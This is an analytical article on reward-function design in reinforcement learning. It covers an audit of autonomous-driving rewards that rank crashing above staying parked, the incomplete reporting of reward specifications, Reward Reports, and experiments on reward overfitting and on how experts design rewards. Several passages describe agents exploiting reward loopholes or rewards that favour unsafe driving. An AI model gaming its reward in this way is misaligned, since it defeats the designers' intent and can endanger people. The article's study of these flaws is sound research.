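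The preprint and journal versions of the audit both print −515.71 instead, which is the value you get if you leave v² out of the collision penalty. The error seems to affect only the printed return, because both versions also give p = 0.9617 and 1.02 km per collision, which match −2,342. With −515.71, p would be 0.82 and the indifference point only 0.20 km. *LeTS-Drive* would still have the strictest of the nine reward functions, but by a much smaller margin over Isele and colleagues' 0.11 km.

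### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with the crash rates of American drivers in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the highest rate of any age group, with 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 112,000 km. For a drunk driver of that age, Knox and colleagues multiply the crash rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08.

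Under all nine reward functions, driving can score higher than parking even if the car crashes far more often than this drunk teenager. According to the audit, this holds under the strictest, *LeTS-Drive*, for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often. The source figures give a factor of nearly 3,000, because the teenager drives about 3,040 km per crash (112,000 km divided by 37) and the *LeTS-Drive* threshold is 1.02 km. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulator can count every contact, so the true gap is smaller. Closing it would take thousands of unreported bumps for every reported crash.

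The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because in all nine reward functions a clean drive has a higher return than a crash, so an agent that can avoid crashing gains by doing so. *LeTS-Drive* had collisions in 0.2% of its drives, or about one per 20 km on 40-metre routes, which is about twenty times safer than its indifference point. The reward function also penalised worse driving heavily. A simpler collision-avoidance method tested in the same paper crashed in 17% of drives. At its average speed, collisions alone lost it about 283 points per drive, more than the 120 points lost by staying parked.

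The indifference point matters most when the agent can't drive safely, either because it is unskilled or because conditions are bad. People sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, but an agent that maximises one of the seven failing reward functions would set off even if it were certain to crash halfway, because that earns more reward than staying parked.

### Objections to the two tests

A designer may have a practical reason for keeping crash penalties low. An agent crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty is too large, it may correctly learn that staying still is the best it can do, then never gather the experience it needs to improve. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) similarly warns, in explaining its penalty for leaving the lane, that with excessive punishment the car tends to settle into waiting for the run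 to end.

A clean drive on a 1 km route earns 1,003 points under the CARLA reward, so the crash penalty would have to be about 3 million points to match even the drunk teenager's 3,040 km per collision. With that penalty, the best choice by far for the agent trained in *CARLA* would have been to stay parked, because it hit a static object every 0.42 km on average in its training town.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use explicit and careful reward shaping. They also point out that no single low penalty works throughout training, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving would have to rise as the agent improves. They suggest fixing the task's reward at a realistic risk tolerance and treating the lower penalty as temporary shaping, to be raised during training until it reaches the true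 value. The final reward function would then pass both tests, even though the agent began with a more lenient one.

This answers the objection in principle, but the audit doesn't test it. Its conclusion leaves for future work a demonstration that agents can learn from a reward function that passes the first three checks. *CaRL* doesn't provide one, because its route-completion reward also ranks crashing halfway along the route above staying parked.

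One of the seven failures, in Jaritz and colleagues' paper, is easy to excuse because a crash in their racing game hurts nobody. According to the audit, real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to the game. Six of the other eight reward functions also fail.

The assumed route lengths have little effect on the first test. The audit uses 1 km wherever a paper doesn't give enough information, and a longer route gives the car more time to collect reward before it crashes. But with the other assumptions unchanged, all seven functions would still rank the crash above parking on any route longer than about 60 metres. Route length affects the indifference points much more. If the routes in *LeTS-Drive* were 80 metres instead of 40, the car would also have to move twice as fast to finish in the same time, and the indifference point would rise from 1 km to about 7 km, which is still less than 1/400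 of the drunk teenager's 3,040 km.

The return for staying parked can depend just as much on the time limit. Isele and colleagues used a limit of 20 seconds when the view was clear and 60 seconds when it was blocked. The audit uses the shorter limit. Using the longer one, with nothing else changed, would lower the indifference point from 0.11 km to 0.05 km. *LeTS-Drive* passes the first test partly because the audit ends the parked run after two minutes. Without a limit, the parked car would keep losing 1 point per second, and after about 39 minutes its return would fall below the crash's.

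## What papers leave out about their reward functions

An auditor can only judge what authors disclose, so it is also worth counting what papers leave out. Knox and colleagues found a thorough description of the problem specification in only one of their ten focus papers, the 2018 paper by Liang and colleagues. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors to get the missing details.

### The gaps in nine driving papers

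The authors' replies, together with a step length that *CARLA* never gives, show where the gaps were.

| Part of the specification | Papers with a gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 7 | Huegle and colleagues don't give one |
| Termination conditions | 5 | Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka omit the 50-second time limit |
| Reward function | 4 | Toromanoff and colleagues omit the exact formula for the heading term |
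| Step length | 3 | Jaritz and colleagues don't give the 33 milliseconds per step |

Some of the nine came close to a full description. Isele and colleagues, for example, left out only the discount factor.

In at least five of the seven cases where the discount factor was missing, it was 0.99. That value is conventional, which may be why authors don't state it. But *LeTS-Drive* used 1, and Liang and colleagues, who did state theirs, used 0.9. With steps of a tenth of a second, a reward five seconds ahead counts for 61% of its undiscounted value at 0.99 and for 0.5% at 0.9.

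Readers also need to know how often the algorithm applies the discount. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's simulator computes a reward every 100 milliseconds, but the agent decides only every 400 milliseconds. An author confirmed that discounting happens at each decision. A reward ten seconds ahead therefore keeps 78% of its value, whereas discounting every 100 milliseconds would leave 37%.

A small detail missing from a paper's reward function can greatly change the calculated return. Wang and colleagues reward their car for its distance from the nearest vehicle, but their paper doesn't say what happens when there is no vehicle within 20 metres. One of them explained that the code then uses default distances of 20 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, which are worth 7.5 points per second. Under the audit's assumptions, a clean one-kilometre drive takes a minute and earns 549.6 points, 450 of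 which come from these defaults. A reader who assumed that the car earns nothing for distance on an empty road would calculate a return of about 100.

*LeTS-Drive* doesn't give the unit of speed for its collision penalty, which depends on the square of the speed. An author said the unit was metres per second. At the system's average speed, a reader who assumed kilometres per hour would calculate a penalty of about 24,000 instead of 2,300.

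Authors can't always supply details missing from their papers. The motorway paper by Min, Kim and Huh doesn't state how much simulated time a step represents, and its first author did not know when asked, so the audit assumed 30 steps per second. At top speed the car earns 1 point per step, so a third of a second of driving offsets the collision penalty of 10. If a step lasted one second, offsetting the penalty would take ten seconds. The run that ends in a crash would still have a higher return than staying parked, but the penalty would matter far more to an agent deciding whether to attempt a risky manoeuvre.

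### How a time limit can reverse a ranking

Isele and colleagues' reward function for crossing a junction adds 1 for reaching the other side and subtracts 10 for a collision. It also subtracts 0.01 at every 200-millisecond step, so an agent that waits loses 0.05 points per second. The paper gives its time limits, which are 20 and 60 seconds. If it had left them out, someone rebuilding the task might have chosen 300 seconds. The table compares the return for waiting until time runs out under each limit with the return for crashing two seconds into the run.

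| Run | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, 20-second limit | −1 | −0.63 |
| Wait, 60-second limit | −3 | −0.95 |
| Wait, 300-second limit | −15 | −1.00 |
| Crash after two seconds | −10.1 | −9.2 |

Without discounting, waiting is better than crashing if the time limit is 20 seconds, but worse if it is 300 seconds. The switch happens at about 202 seconds. With a longer limit, an agent that can cross safely should still do so, but one that cannot would lose less by crashing early than by waiting, because the crash stops the deductions.

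With γ = 0.99, waiting is always better than crashing, because the total penalty for waiting is at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 point, far less than the penalty for a crash. Isele and colleagues left out only one number, the discount factor, so readers could not tell from the paper alone whether a longer time limit would be safe.

The team also learned from an author that Huegle and colleagues' task has no time limit or termination condition. The agent earns up to 1 point per two-second step forever. Without discounting, a good driver's return would be infinite, so two good drivers could not be compared by their totals. With γ = 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100.

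### Counts from traffic signals and intensive care

Reviews in other fields have counted missing reward details, but by different rules. Noaeen, Naik and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control*, covered 160 peer-reviewed papers published between 1994 and March 2020, all of which tested or proposed control of signals at two or more intersections. For each paper they recorded which measurements made up the reward, such as queue length or delay. In 18 papers, or 11%, this information was not available. (The review gives 7%, which does not match 18 out of 160.)

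The discount factor was missing more often, in 60 of the 160 papers. This count understates the omissions, because papers that mentioned their learning parameters most commonly gave only a range of 0 to 1, which is true of almost any discount factor.

The rule for the reward was also lenient, since it required papers to state only what the reward measures. A paper could pass by naming queue length and waiting time without giving their weights. If ten cars have waited an average of 30 seconds each, and the number of cars and the average wait are weighted equally, waiting time counts three times as much as queue length. If the wait has only a tenth of the weight, queue length counts more than three times as much as waiting time. The traffic signals could behave quite differently in the two cases.

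Reporting of the reward looks much better in intensive care research. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) assessed 79 studies of treatments that vary during a patient's stay. Thirty-one used reinforcement learning, and the others used statistical methods for estimating treatment effects. Two reviewers independently judged whether each study reported its outcome, which for reinforcement learning meant defining the reward. Seventy-eight of the 79 studies did, so at most one of the 31 failed to define its reward.

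The same reviewers found larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 79 studies, 33 did not report their analysis plan in enough detail for someone with the data to reproduce the modelling. Sixteen did not fully report the follow-up period, which includes when it ends and how long each time step lasts. These are roughly the termination conditions and step length of a driving task. Both totals cover all the methods together, so they don't give a rate for reinforcement learning. The reviewers initially agreed on 86% of the 1,183 items they coded and settled the rest by discussion. The driving audit has no comparable figure for agreement.

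The subject may explain part of the contrast with driving. Eleven of the 31 reinforcement learning studies had death as their main outcome, and a reward for survival takes one sentence to define. Another 13 combined several outcomes, which usually requires weights. The standards also differ. Nine of the ten driving papers failed a test that required all four parts of the specification, but only four had gaps in the reward function itself. Some of those four, such as *LeTS-Drive*, which leaves out a unit, might well have passed a test that required only a definition.

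### Reward Reports and other remedies

Knox and colleagues ask authors to publish the full problem specification and explain why they chose it, partly because writing it down may reveal mistakes. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) make a more elaborate proposal in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. A Reward Report is a document that a system's designers keep up to date for as long as people use the system. Some of the same researchers had presented the idea to policymakers earlier that year in a white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*.

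The template has six sections:

1. *System details* names who is responsible for the system and the period in which the reward function is in use.
2. *Optimization intent* explains the goal, lists the measures inside and outside the reward, and records known cases of agents exploiting similar rewards.
3. *Institutional interface* covers the people and organisations that the system affects and how they can contest its decisions.
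4. *Implementation* describes the reward, the environment, the measurements and the algorithm.
5. *Evaluation* describes tests before and after deployment.
6. *System maintenance* sets dates and events that require a new review, and contains a changelog.

The documentation that Gilbert and colleagues propose would include information that the driving papers left out. Designers must state whether they tuned the reward to produce a particular behaviour, how they scaled terms that they added together, which measures they used for tuning but did not include in the reward, and whether they tried other algorithms. An auditor could use the answers to detect trial-and-error design without writing to anyone. The changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other machine learning documentation, could also prevent undocumented changes to benchmark rewards.

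The template's questions about time cover the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the system plans, but don't name the discount factor, the termination conditions or the step length. A designer could answer every question in general terms and omit the numbers needed to calculate a return. For a research paper, four required entries with numbers and units would be shorter and easier to check.

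The 2022 paper includes four example reports, for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The proposers corresponded with BlenderBot 3's designers to prepare that example. The examples show that people can fill in the template for very different systems, but not that other teams use it or that it improves their rewards.

Medical researchers also have checklists. Smit and colleagues recommend describing each study as if it were a randomised trial, with its treatments, follow-up period, outcome and analysis set out in advance. Only 30 of the 79 studies they reviewed fully reported all five components they assessed. In 2023 they expected a forthcoming guideline, PRECOG, to improve reporting, but it covers the assumptions behind causal claims and the evaluation of models. Researchers could follow such guidance closely without explaining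 how they chose the weights in their reward functions.

### Whether released code is enough

Publishing the code would have filled most of the gaps in the driving papers. Code contains the weights, the default distances and usually the discount factor, so readers don't have to rely on an author's memory several years later. They can also use it to correct a printed formula that leaves out a term, as the general formula for highway-env does.

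Many papers do not release their code, which leaves readers with only the paper itself to go on. Noaeen and colleagues reviewed 160 traffic-signal papers and list only ten as having code available. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) reports that most studies in its field release neither training code nor the settings used.

Available code doesn't replace a full description of the reward function. A repository may offer several reward functions and dozens of settings, and readers need to know which combination produced the published results. Jaritz and colleagues' racing paper, for example, compares four reward functions. Part of the specification may also be in a simulator or library that the repository doesn't include, and a later version of that software may behave differently.

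A written description also gives the auditor something to compare the code with. Suppose the code subtracts 0.1 for a collision and the paper omits the weight. The auditor can't tell whether the designer wanted a small penalty or mistyped 10, since the code runs either way. If the paper gives the weight as 10, the error is easy to spot. A table that a program generates from the code would repeat the error, so it is useful for looking up values but not for finding mistakes in them. Only the designer can supply the intended behaviour and the reasons for the weights.

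Smit and colleagues recommend describing a method in enough detail to reproduce it, ideally with code and example data. For a reward function, this description would usually fit in a short table giving the formula with its units, the discount factor, the step length and the rules for ending a run.

### Whether poor reporting goes with poor design

Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers with incomplete specifications also tend to have worse reward functions, but say that confirming this would take a broader analysis. The conjecture is plausible because designers who never thought about the time limit, for example, would neither report it nor notice its effects. But authors may also omit details because of page limits, or because everyone in their field uses the same values.

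The ten focus papers don't support the conjecture, but they can't settle it either, because only one of them is complete. The reward function in that paper, by Liang and colleagues, ranks driving halfway and then crashing above staying parked. The two reward functions that rank those runs correctly, those of *LeTS-Drive* and Isele and colleagues, are in papers that leave out details.

The sample of ten papers is also too small to show precisely how common incomplete reporting was in driving research. If four in ten papers in the field described their reward functions completely, a random sample of ten would contain one such paper or none about one time in twenty. The ten papers were not chosen at random either, but the result is good evidence that incomplete reporting was common in that literature.

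A proper test of the conjecture would need many more papers, with one group of reviewers scoring the reporting and another scoring the design. The second group would need the full specification of every reward function, including those the papers describe incompletely. Otherwise they could not calculate returns for the papers with the largest gaps, and would miss flaws where the conjecture predicts the most flaws.

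## Experiments on reward functions tuned to one learning algorithm

Knox and colleagues warned that a reward function tuned by trial and error may suit only the algorithm used to tune it. Booth and colleagues tested this in a task small enough that they could train agents on thousands of reward functions.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task, adapted from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, takes place on a small grid with internal walls. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

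The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and walk back. On a 6 × 6 grid the walk takes between 5 and 16 steps, depending on which corners hold the food and water. An agent completes a 5-step walk without becoming thirsty about 59% of the time, but a 16-step walk only about 19% of the time, so some layouts are much harder than others.

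The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers, [a, b, c, d], describe the whole reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The function [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric. Raising b above a rewards drinking as a subgoal, and negative values of a and b penalise hunger. If b is at least as high as both c and d, the agent maximises its reward by staying at the water and never eating.

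### A definition of reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call the combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment a *learning context*. In words, a reward function is overfit if it beats some alternative in the contexts where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative over the wider range of contexts that matter. In symbols, r₁ is overfit to the contexts D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ such that

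E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]  and  E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Here M is the task metric, D is the wider range of contexts, and E is the average over agents trained on the given reward function in the given contexts.

Two of the paper's own reward functions fit this definition. The setting that changes is the learning rate, α, which controls how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates. Scores are total steps without hunger over the whole of training, which lasts 2,000 runs, so the upper limit is 400,000. (Scores from the repeat tests, here and below, are midpoints of the ranges in the paper.)

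| Reward function | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 53,800 | 75,900 |
| r₂ = [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 87,400 | 76,700 | 82,000 |

If both learning rates matter equally, r₁ is overfit to the lower one. If the lower rate made up more than about 68% of the contexts in D, r₁ would have the higher average and would not count as overfit relative to r₂. Whether r₁ is overfit therefore depends on which contexts a designer expects other people to use. The definition also sets no minimum margin, so a trivial difference would count.

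### How the rankings changed

For the main experiment, Booth and colleagues built reward functions from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed those that obviously reward staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. They then repeated the training with other discount factors and another learning rate.

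Neural networks take longer to train, so a second experiment used only 107 reward functions, all written by the 30 experts who took part in the other half of the study. Each function encodes the right behaviour at least in easy layouts. The experiment compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, which replaces Q-learning's table with a network, and PPO and A2C, which also train a network to choose actions directly.

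The paper compares two rankings of the same functions using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This is the share of function pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Functions | Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
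| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that knowing which of two reward functions works better in one context barely helps predict which works better in another. The functions' relative performance was most similar under PPO and A2C, and the best of the 107 functions for both was [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric with no shaping.

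### Why a reward can fail at a higher discount factor

Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents on the reward functions with the largest reversals. The function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] scored about 94,300 with γ = 0.8, or 47 steps without hunger per run, but 12,600 with γ = 0.99, or 6 steps per run.

With the higher discount factor, the problem must lie in learning, because the reward function still describes the task well. Every run lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to all four rewards does not change which policy is best, and neither does then dividing them by 1.1. The result is [0, 0, 0, 1], which rewards the agent only for being neither hungry nor thirsty.

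The paper gives no cause, but *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a likely one. An agent's estimate of the future return from a state contains a constant equal to the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. This constant is the same for every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose actions, but the agent still has to learn it. In the paper's three-state example, where the average reward is 1, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92 with γ = 0.8, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 with γ = 0.99. The differences between states hardly change, while the constant grows from 5 to 100.

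Under [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], an agent that has not yet learned to eat earns −1 per step, so its value estimates approach −5 with γ = 0.8 and −100 with γ = 0.99. If the estimates start at zero, each needs roughly 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates to cover most of that distance. With α = 0.05, this is 100 updates for γ = 0.8 and 2,000 for γ = 0.99. The 6 × 6 grid has 444 reachable state-action pairs, so 400,000 training steps allow an average of about 900 updates per pair, which is more than enough for γ = 0.8 but too few for γ = 0.99.

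Until the estimates settle, the agent often rates what it has already tried below what it has tried less. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes the same effect as a benefit, showing that shifting rewards downwards encourages exploration because it acts like starting with optimistic estimates. Here the agent would spend most of its training exploring.

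This explanation fits the other reversals. Of the six functions retested with different discount factors, five did worse at 0.99, and all five subtract at least 0.5 for every hungry step. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) also found that all five neural-network algorithms it tested did poorly with large discount factors or a constant added to every reward. However, its tasks have no time limit, and it notes that short runs can hide the effect. A direct test would take little effort, because [0, 0, 0, 1] was eligible for the original grid of 5,196. If the explanation is right, it should have scored much better than its equivalent at γ = 0.99.

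The sixth function, [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], shows the opposite pattern, with 99,100 at γ = 0.99 and 9,900 at γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.5, an agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a return of −0.1. If it drinks, it loses 0.1 per step instead of 0.05 on the way to the food. Over a five-step walk, the discounted loss is 0.19, and earning the maximum reward of 1 at every later step would add only 0.06, so the agent does better never to drink. Booth and colleagues treat the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm, but here it changes which policy is best, so even a perfect learner would have failed at γ = 0.5.

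### Comparing algorithms and removing components

Whether Q-learning works better with γ = 0.8 or γ = 0.99 can depend on the reward function, and the difference can be reliable in either direction. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], Q-learning scores 94,300 at γ = 0.8 and 12,600 at γ = 0.99. With [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], it scores 81,600 at γ = 0.8 and 99,100 at γ = 0.99.

Tuning a reward function with one algorithm can also bias comparisons between algorithms. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN scored about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000 in repeat tests. If a designer had tuned that function with DDQN, the comparison would partly measure the tuning. Rankings of algorithms on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, also depend on which version of the reward function the researchers used.

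An *ablation study* removes one component of an algorithm to see how much it contributes. Booth and colleagues point out that if the designer tuned the reward with the component in place, removing it may lower performance merely because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. The learning-rate scores above suggest how large this effect could be. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 costs 44,300 points with r₁ but only 10,700 with r₂, so the same change looks about four times as harmful with r₁.

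They propose defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm. Researchers would score every algorithm on the first reward and could tune the second separately for each algorithm. The comparison would be fair only if each algorithm got a similar amount of tuning, which multiplies the work.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Low correlations can also come from unreliable scores. Each ranking is based on ten agents per function, and the layout of food and water varies. Booth and colleagues don't report how well two rankings agree when only the random seeds (the numbers that determine chance events in training) change. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from changing the context.

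Some of the difference between algorithms is clearly noise. Over the first ten agents, the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Adding thirty more agents cut the gap roughly in half, as one would expect after picking the most extreme of many noisy results.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example from another set of grid tasks. Two search methods each selected their three best reward functions, based on three training seeds per task. All three finalists from the first method outscored all three from the second. On ten new seeds per task, with the same algorithm and settings, all three from the second method outscored all three from the first. Kendall's τ between the two rankings of the six is −0.33, although finalists are an unfavourable sample because the search picked them for high scores.

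The many poor candidates in the grid of 5,196 make this problem worse. If the agent learns almost nothing from most functions, their order is mostly random. Even if two contexts agreed perfectly on which 190 functions were best, but the order within that group and within the rest were random, the correlation would be only 0.07, the value reported for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8.

The repeat tests of the winners suggest that sensible rewards transfer better than the correlations imply, at least across discount factors. The table compares the winner of each ten-agent ranking with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which won at the standard settings of γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05. Each score comes from 1,000 agents.

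| Changed setting | Winner there | Winner's score | Score of [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 98,700 | 100,700 |
| γ = 0.8 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 87,700 | 107,300 |
| α = 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 76,700 | 53,800 |

One function therefore matches or outperforms the supposed winners at every discount factor tested. Booth and colleagues count 16 of 18 such comparisons as evidence that the best reward depends on the context. The first two rows of this table are the two exceptions.

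A designer who worked only at γ = 0.99 could not have known which reward function would also do well at other values of γ. At that setting, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] score within about 1% of each other, but at γ = 0.5 the first scores ten times as much as the second. The 107 expert-written functions are a fairer sample than the grid, and their rankings agree no better on the whole. In that sample, though, each neural-network algorithm had only one group of settings, so a low score may reflect poor settings as much as an unsuitable reward.

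Two of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile with its description of the experiment. The stated filter would leave 3,996 reward functions, but the paper reports 5,196. With 5,196 functions, the probability of a τ as large as 0.04 arising by chance is far below 0.001, but the paper gives 0.07. Neither discrepancy makes the correlations higher, but the set of functions may differ from the one described.

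### Larger tasks and later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the 5,196-function experiment. The closest larger test is in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, by Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024). In a simulated moon landing, they varied one reward weight together with one PPO setting, using 100 values of each, and measured landing time. The best weight for distance depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, the best weight for velocity less so, and the best weight for tilting hardly at all. Reward and algorithm therefore interact in a more complex task too, but the strength of the interaction varies by reward term.

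They also compared tuning the reward weights, the algorithm's settings, and both. For a simulated humanoid that has to walk as far as possible, PPO scored 4,464 with only the reward tuned, 4,826 with only the settings tuned, and 5,433 with both. For a simpler four-legged robot, tuning both gave 8,049 and tuning only the settings gave 8,111. Keeping the reward fixed while tuning the algorithm can therefore lower the score in some tasks but not others.

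Metoyer tested a change of environment, which also counts as a change of learning context. A reward function selected on two tasks helped PPO on a third, compared with using the task's own reward alone, but PPO solved the third task on only 4 of 20 seeds. With a hand-designed reward that used events specific to that task, PPO solved it on all 20. Metoyer then added a single action to one of the original tasks that let the agent reset the internal needs measured by the reward, and the average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14.

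Automated reward design could produce overfitting just as manual tuning can. In one round of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, the model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a robot arm. PPO agents trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best function for further revision, so the choice depended on performance with one algorithm and one training length. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which describes this example, tested 30 design choices for such systems across nine tasks and found that only four clearly helped. That result concerns the methods for finding rewards. Testing the finished reward functions for overfitting would require training agents on them with a different algorithm.

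## Watching experts write reward functions

Booth and colleagues also studied how designers come to make mistakes. They surveyed practitioners about their most recent reward function and asked 30 people to design one while thinking aloud.

### A survey of 24 practitioners

Booth and colleagues recruited respondents from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, and accepted only people who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of the 24 who completed the survey, half had most recently worked on a robotics task and a third on a grid world.

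Twenty-two of the 24 experts (92%) had refined their reward function by trial and error, which is consistent with the driving audit, where the figure was eight out of eight. Fifteen had started from a reward function someone else had written, so a flaw in one project can easily pass to the next.

To judge their reward functions, 18 experts watched the agent after training and 15 plotted some measure of performance. Six plotted the return. Only two scored example runs, which was the closest any of them came to the calculation that compares crashing with staying parked.

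Seven respondents had changed the reward function to close a loophole they had seen an agent exploit. This supports Knox and colleagues' suspicion that designers remove obvious loopholes before publishing. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason. Changing the reward when an agent stops improving can lead to overfitting.

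### Thirty designers and one small task

The participants in the observation study came from four American research universities. They were seventeen doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. They received $40 for an hour, and $10 more if their agent was among the ten best.

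The task was Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent can eat only if it keeps returning to the water. Participants chose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings. While each agent trained, participants saw plots of the task metric and of the return under their own reward function, and a map of where the agent spent its time. They had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

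Booth and colleagues then checked each submission with *value iteration*, which calculates the best policy from the rules of the task, so the learning algorithm could not be the cause of a failure. They called a reward function valid for a layout if its best policy, under the participant's discount factor, kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy under the task metric.

| Grid | Valid with food and water close | Valid with food and water far apart |
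|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

More than half of the participants therefore submitted a reward function that describes the wrong task in at least some layouts. Trial and error was a poor way to notice this, because each new agent got a random layout and only a third of layouts have food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

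Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 28 of the 30 tried more than one. Shaping was used by 29 of them, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the task metric alone. Booth and colleagues see this as a habit that persists even when shaping is unnecessary. The participants' bonus may explain part of it, because it depended on cumulative performance, which favours agents that learn quickly, and shaping can speed up learning in this task.

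### Scoring states one at a time

The researchers summarised every statement in the transcripts and sorted the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes, then 10 broad ones. Participants relied on folklore, intuition, reasoning, hypotheses, trial and error, and random choice, and often switched between them. P25 had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important". About half identified an error at least once before changing their reward function. Others were less systematic, such as P28, who set one of the four values to "some arbitrary small value".

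Most participants (83%) chose their rewards by scoring how good each state is. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and that quenching thirst matters more than satisfying hunger. But the agent maximises the return, which also depends on how long it spends in each state. Only 30% of participants mentioned how reward adds up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions.

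P25 arrived at the reward function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The agent gets −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it is only hungry, −0.35 when it is only thirsty, and 1 when it is neither. The best policy under this function is to stay at the water and never eat, even though the scores look sensible.

A rough average per step shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry, becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, and then drinks. Eleven steps earn 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, or 0.18 per step. (If constant drinking prevents thirst altogether, the average is 0.3.)

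An agent that fetches food walks to it, eats until it is thirsty, and walks back. On 61% of trips, the agent gets thirsty on the way there and has to turn round without eating. The table gives the average over all trips.

| Part of the trip | Average steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking towards the food | 6.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Eating | 3.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Walking back thirsty, then drinking | 7.1 | −1.0 | −7.1 |
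| Whole trip | 17.1 | | −1.4 |

Fetching food therefore averages −0.08 per step. Over a run of 200 steps, the agent would earn about 36 by staying at the water and about −17 by fetching food. This calculation leaves out the −0.35 because the agent is fed and thirsty for at most one step per trip.

P25 could have ranked the four states the same way and got the opposite behaviour. The function [−1.0, −0.5, −0.6, 1.0] keeps that ranking, but staying at the water now averages −0.55 per step and fetching food averages −0.37. Ranking the states correctly is therefore not enough to specify the task, because the sizes of the rewards matter too.

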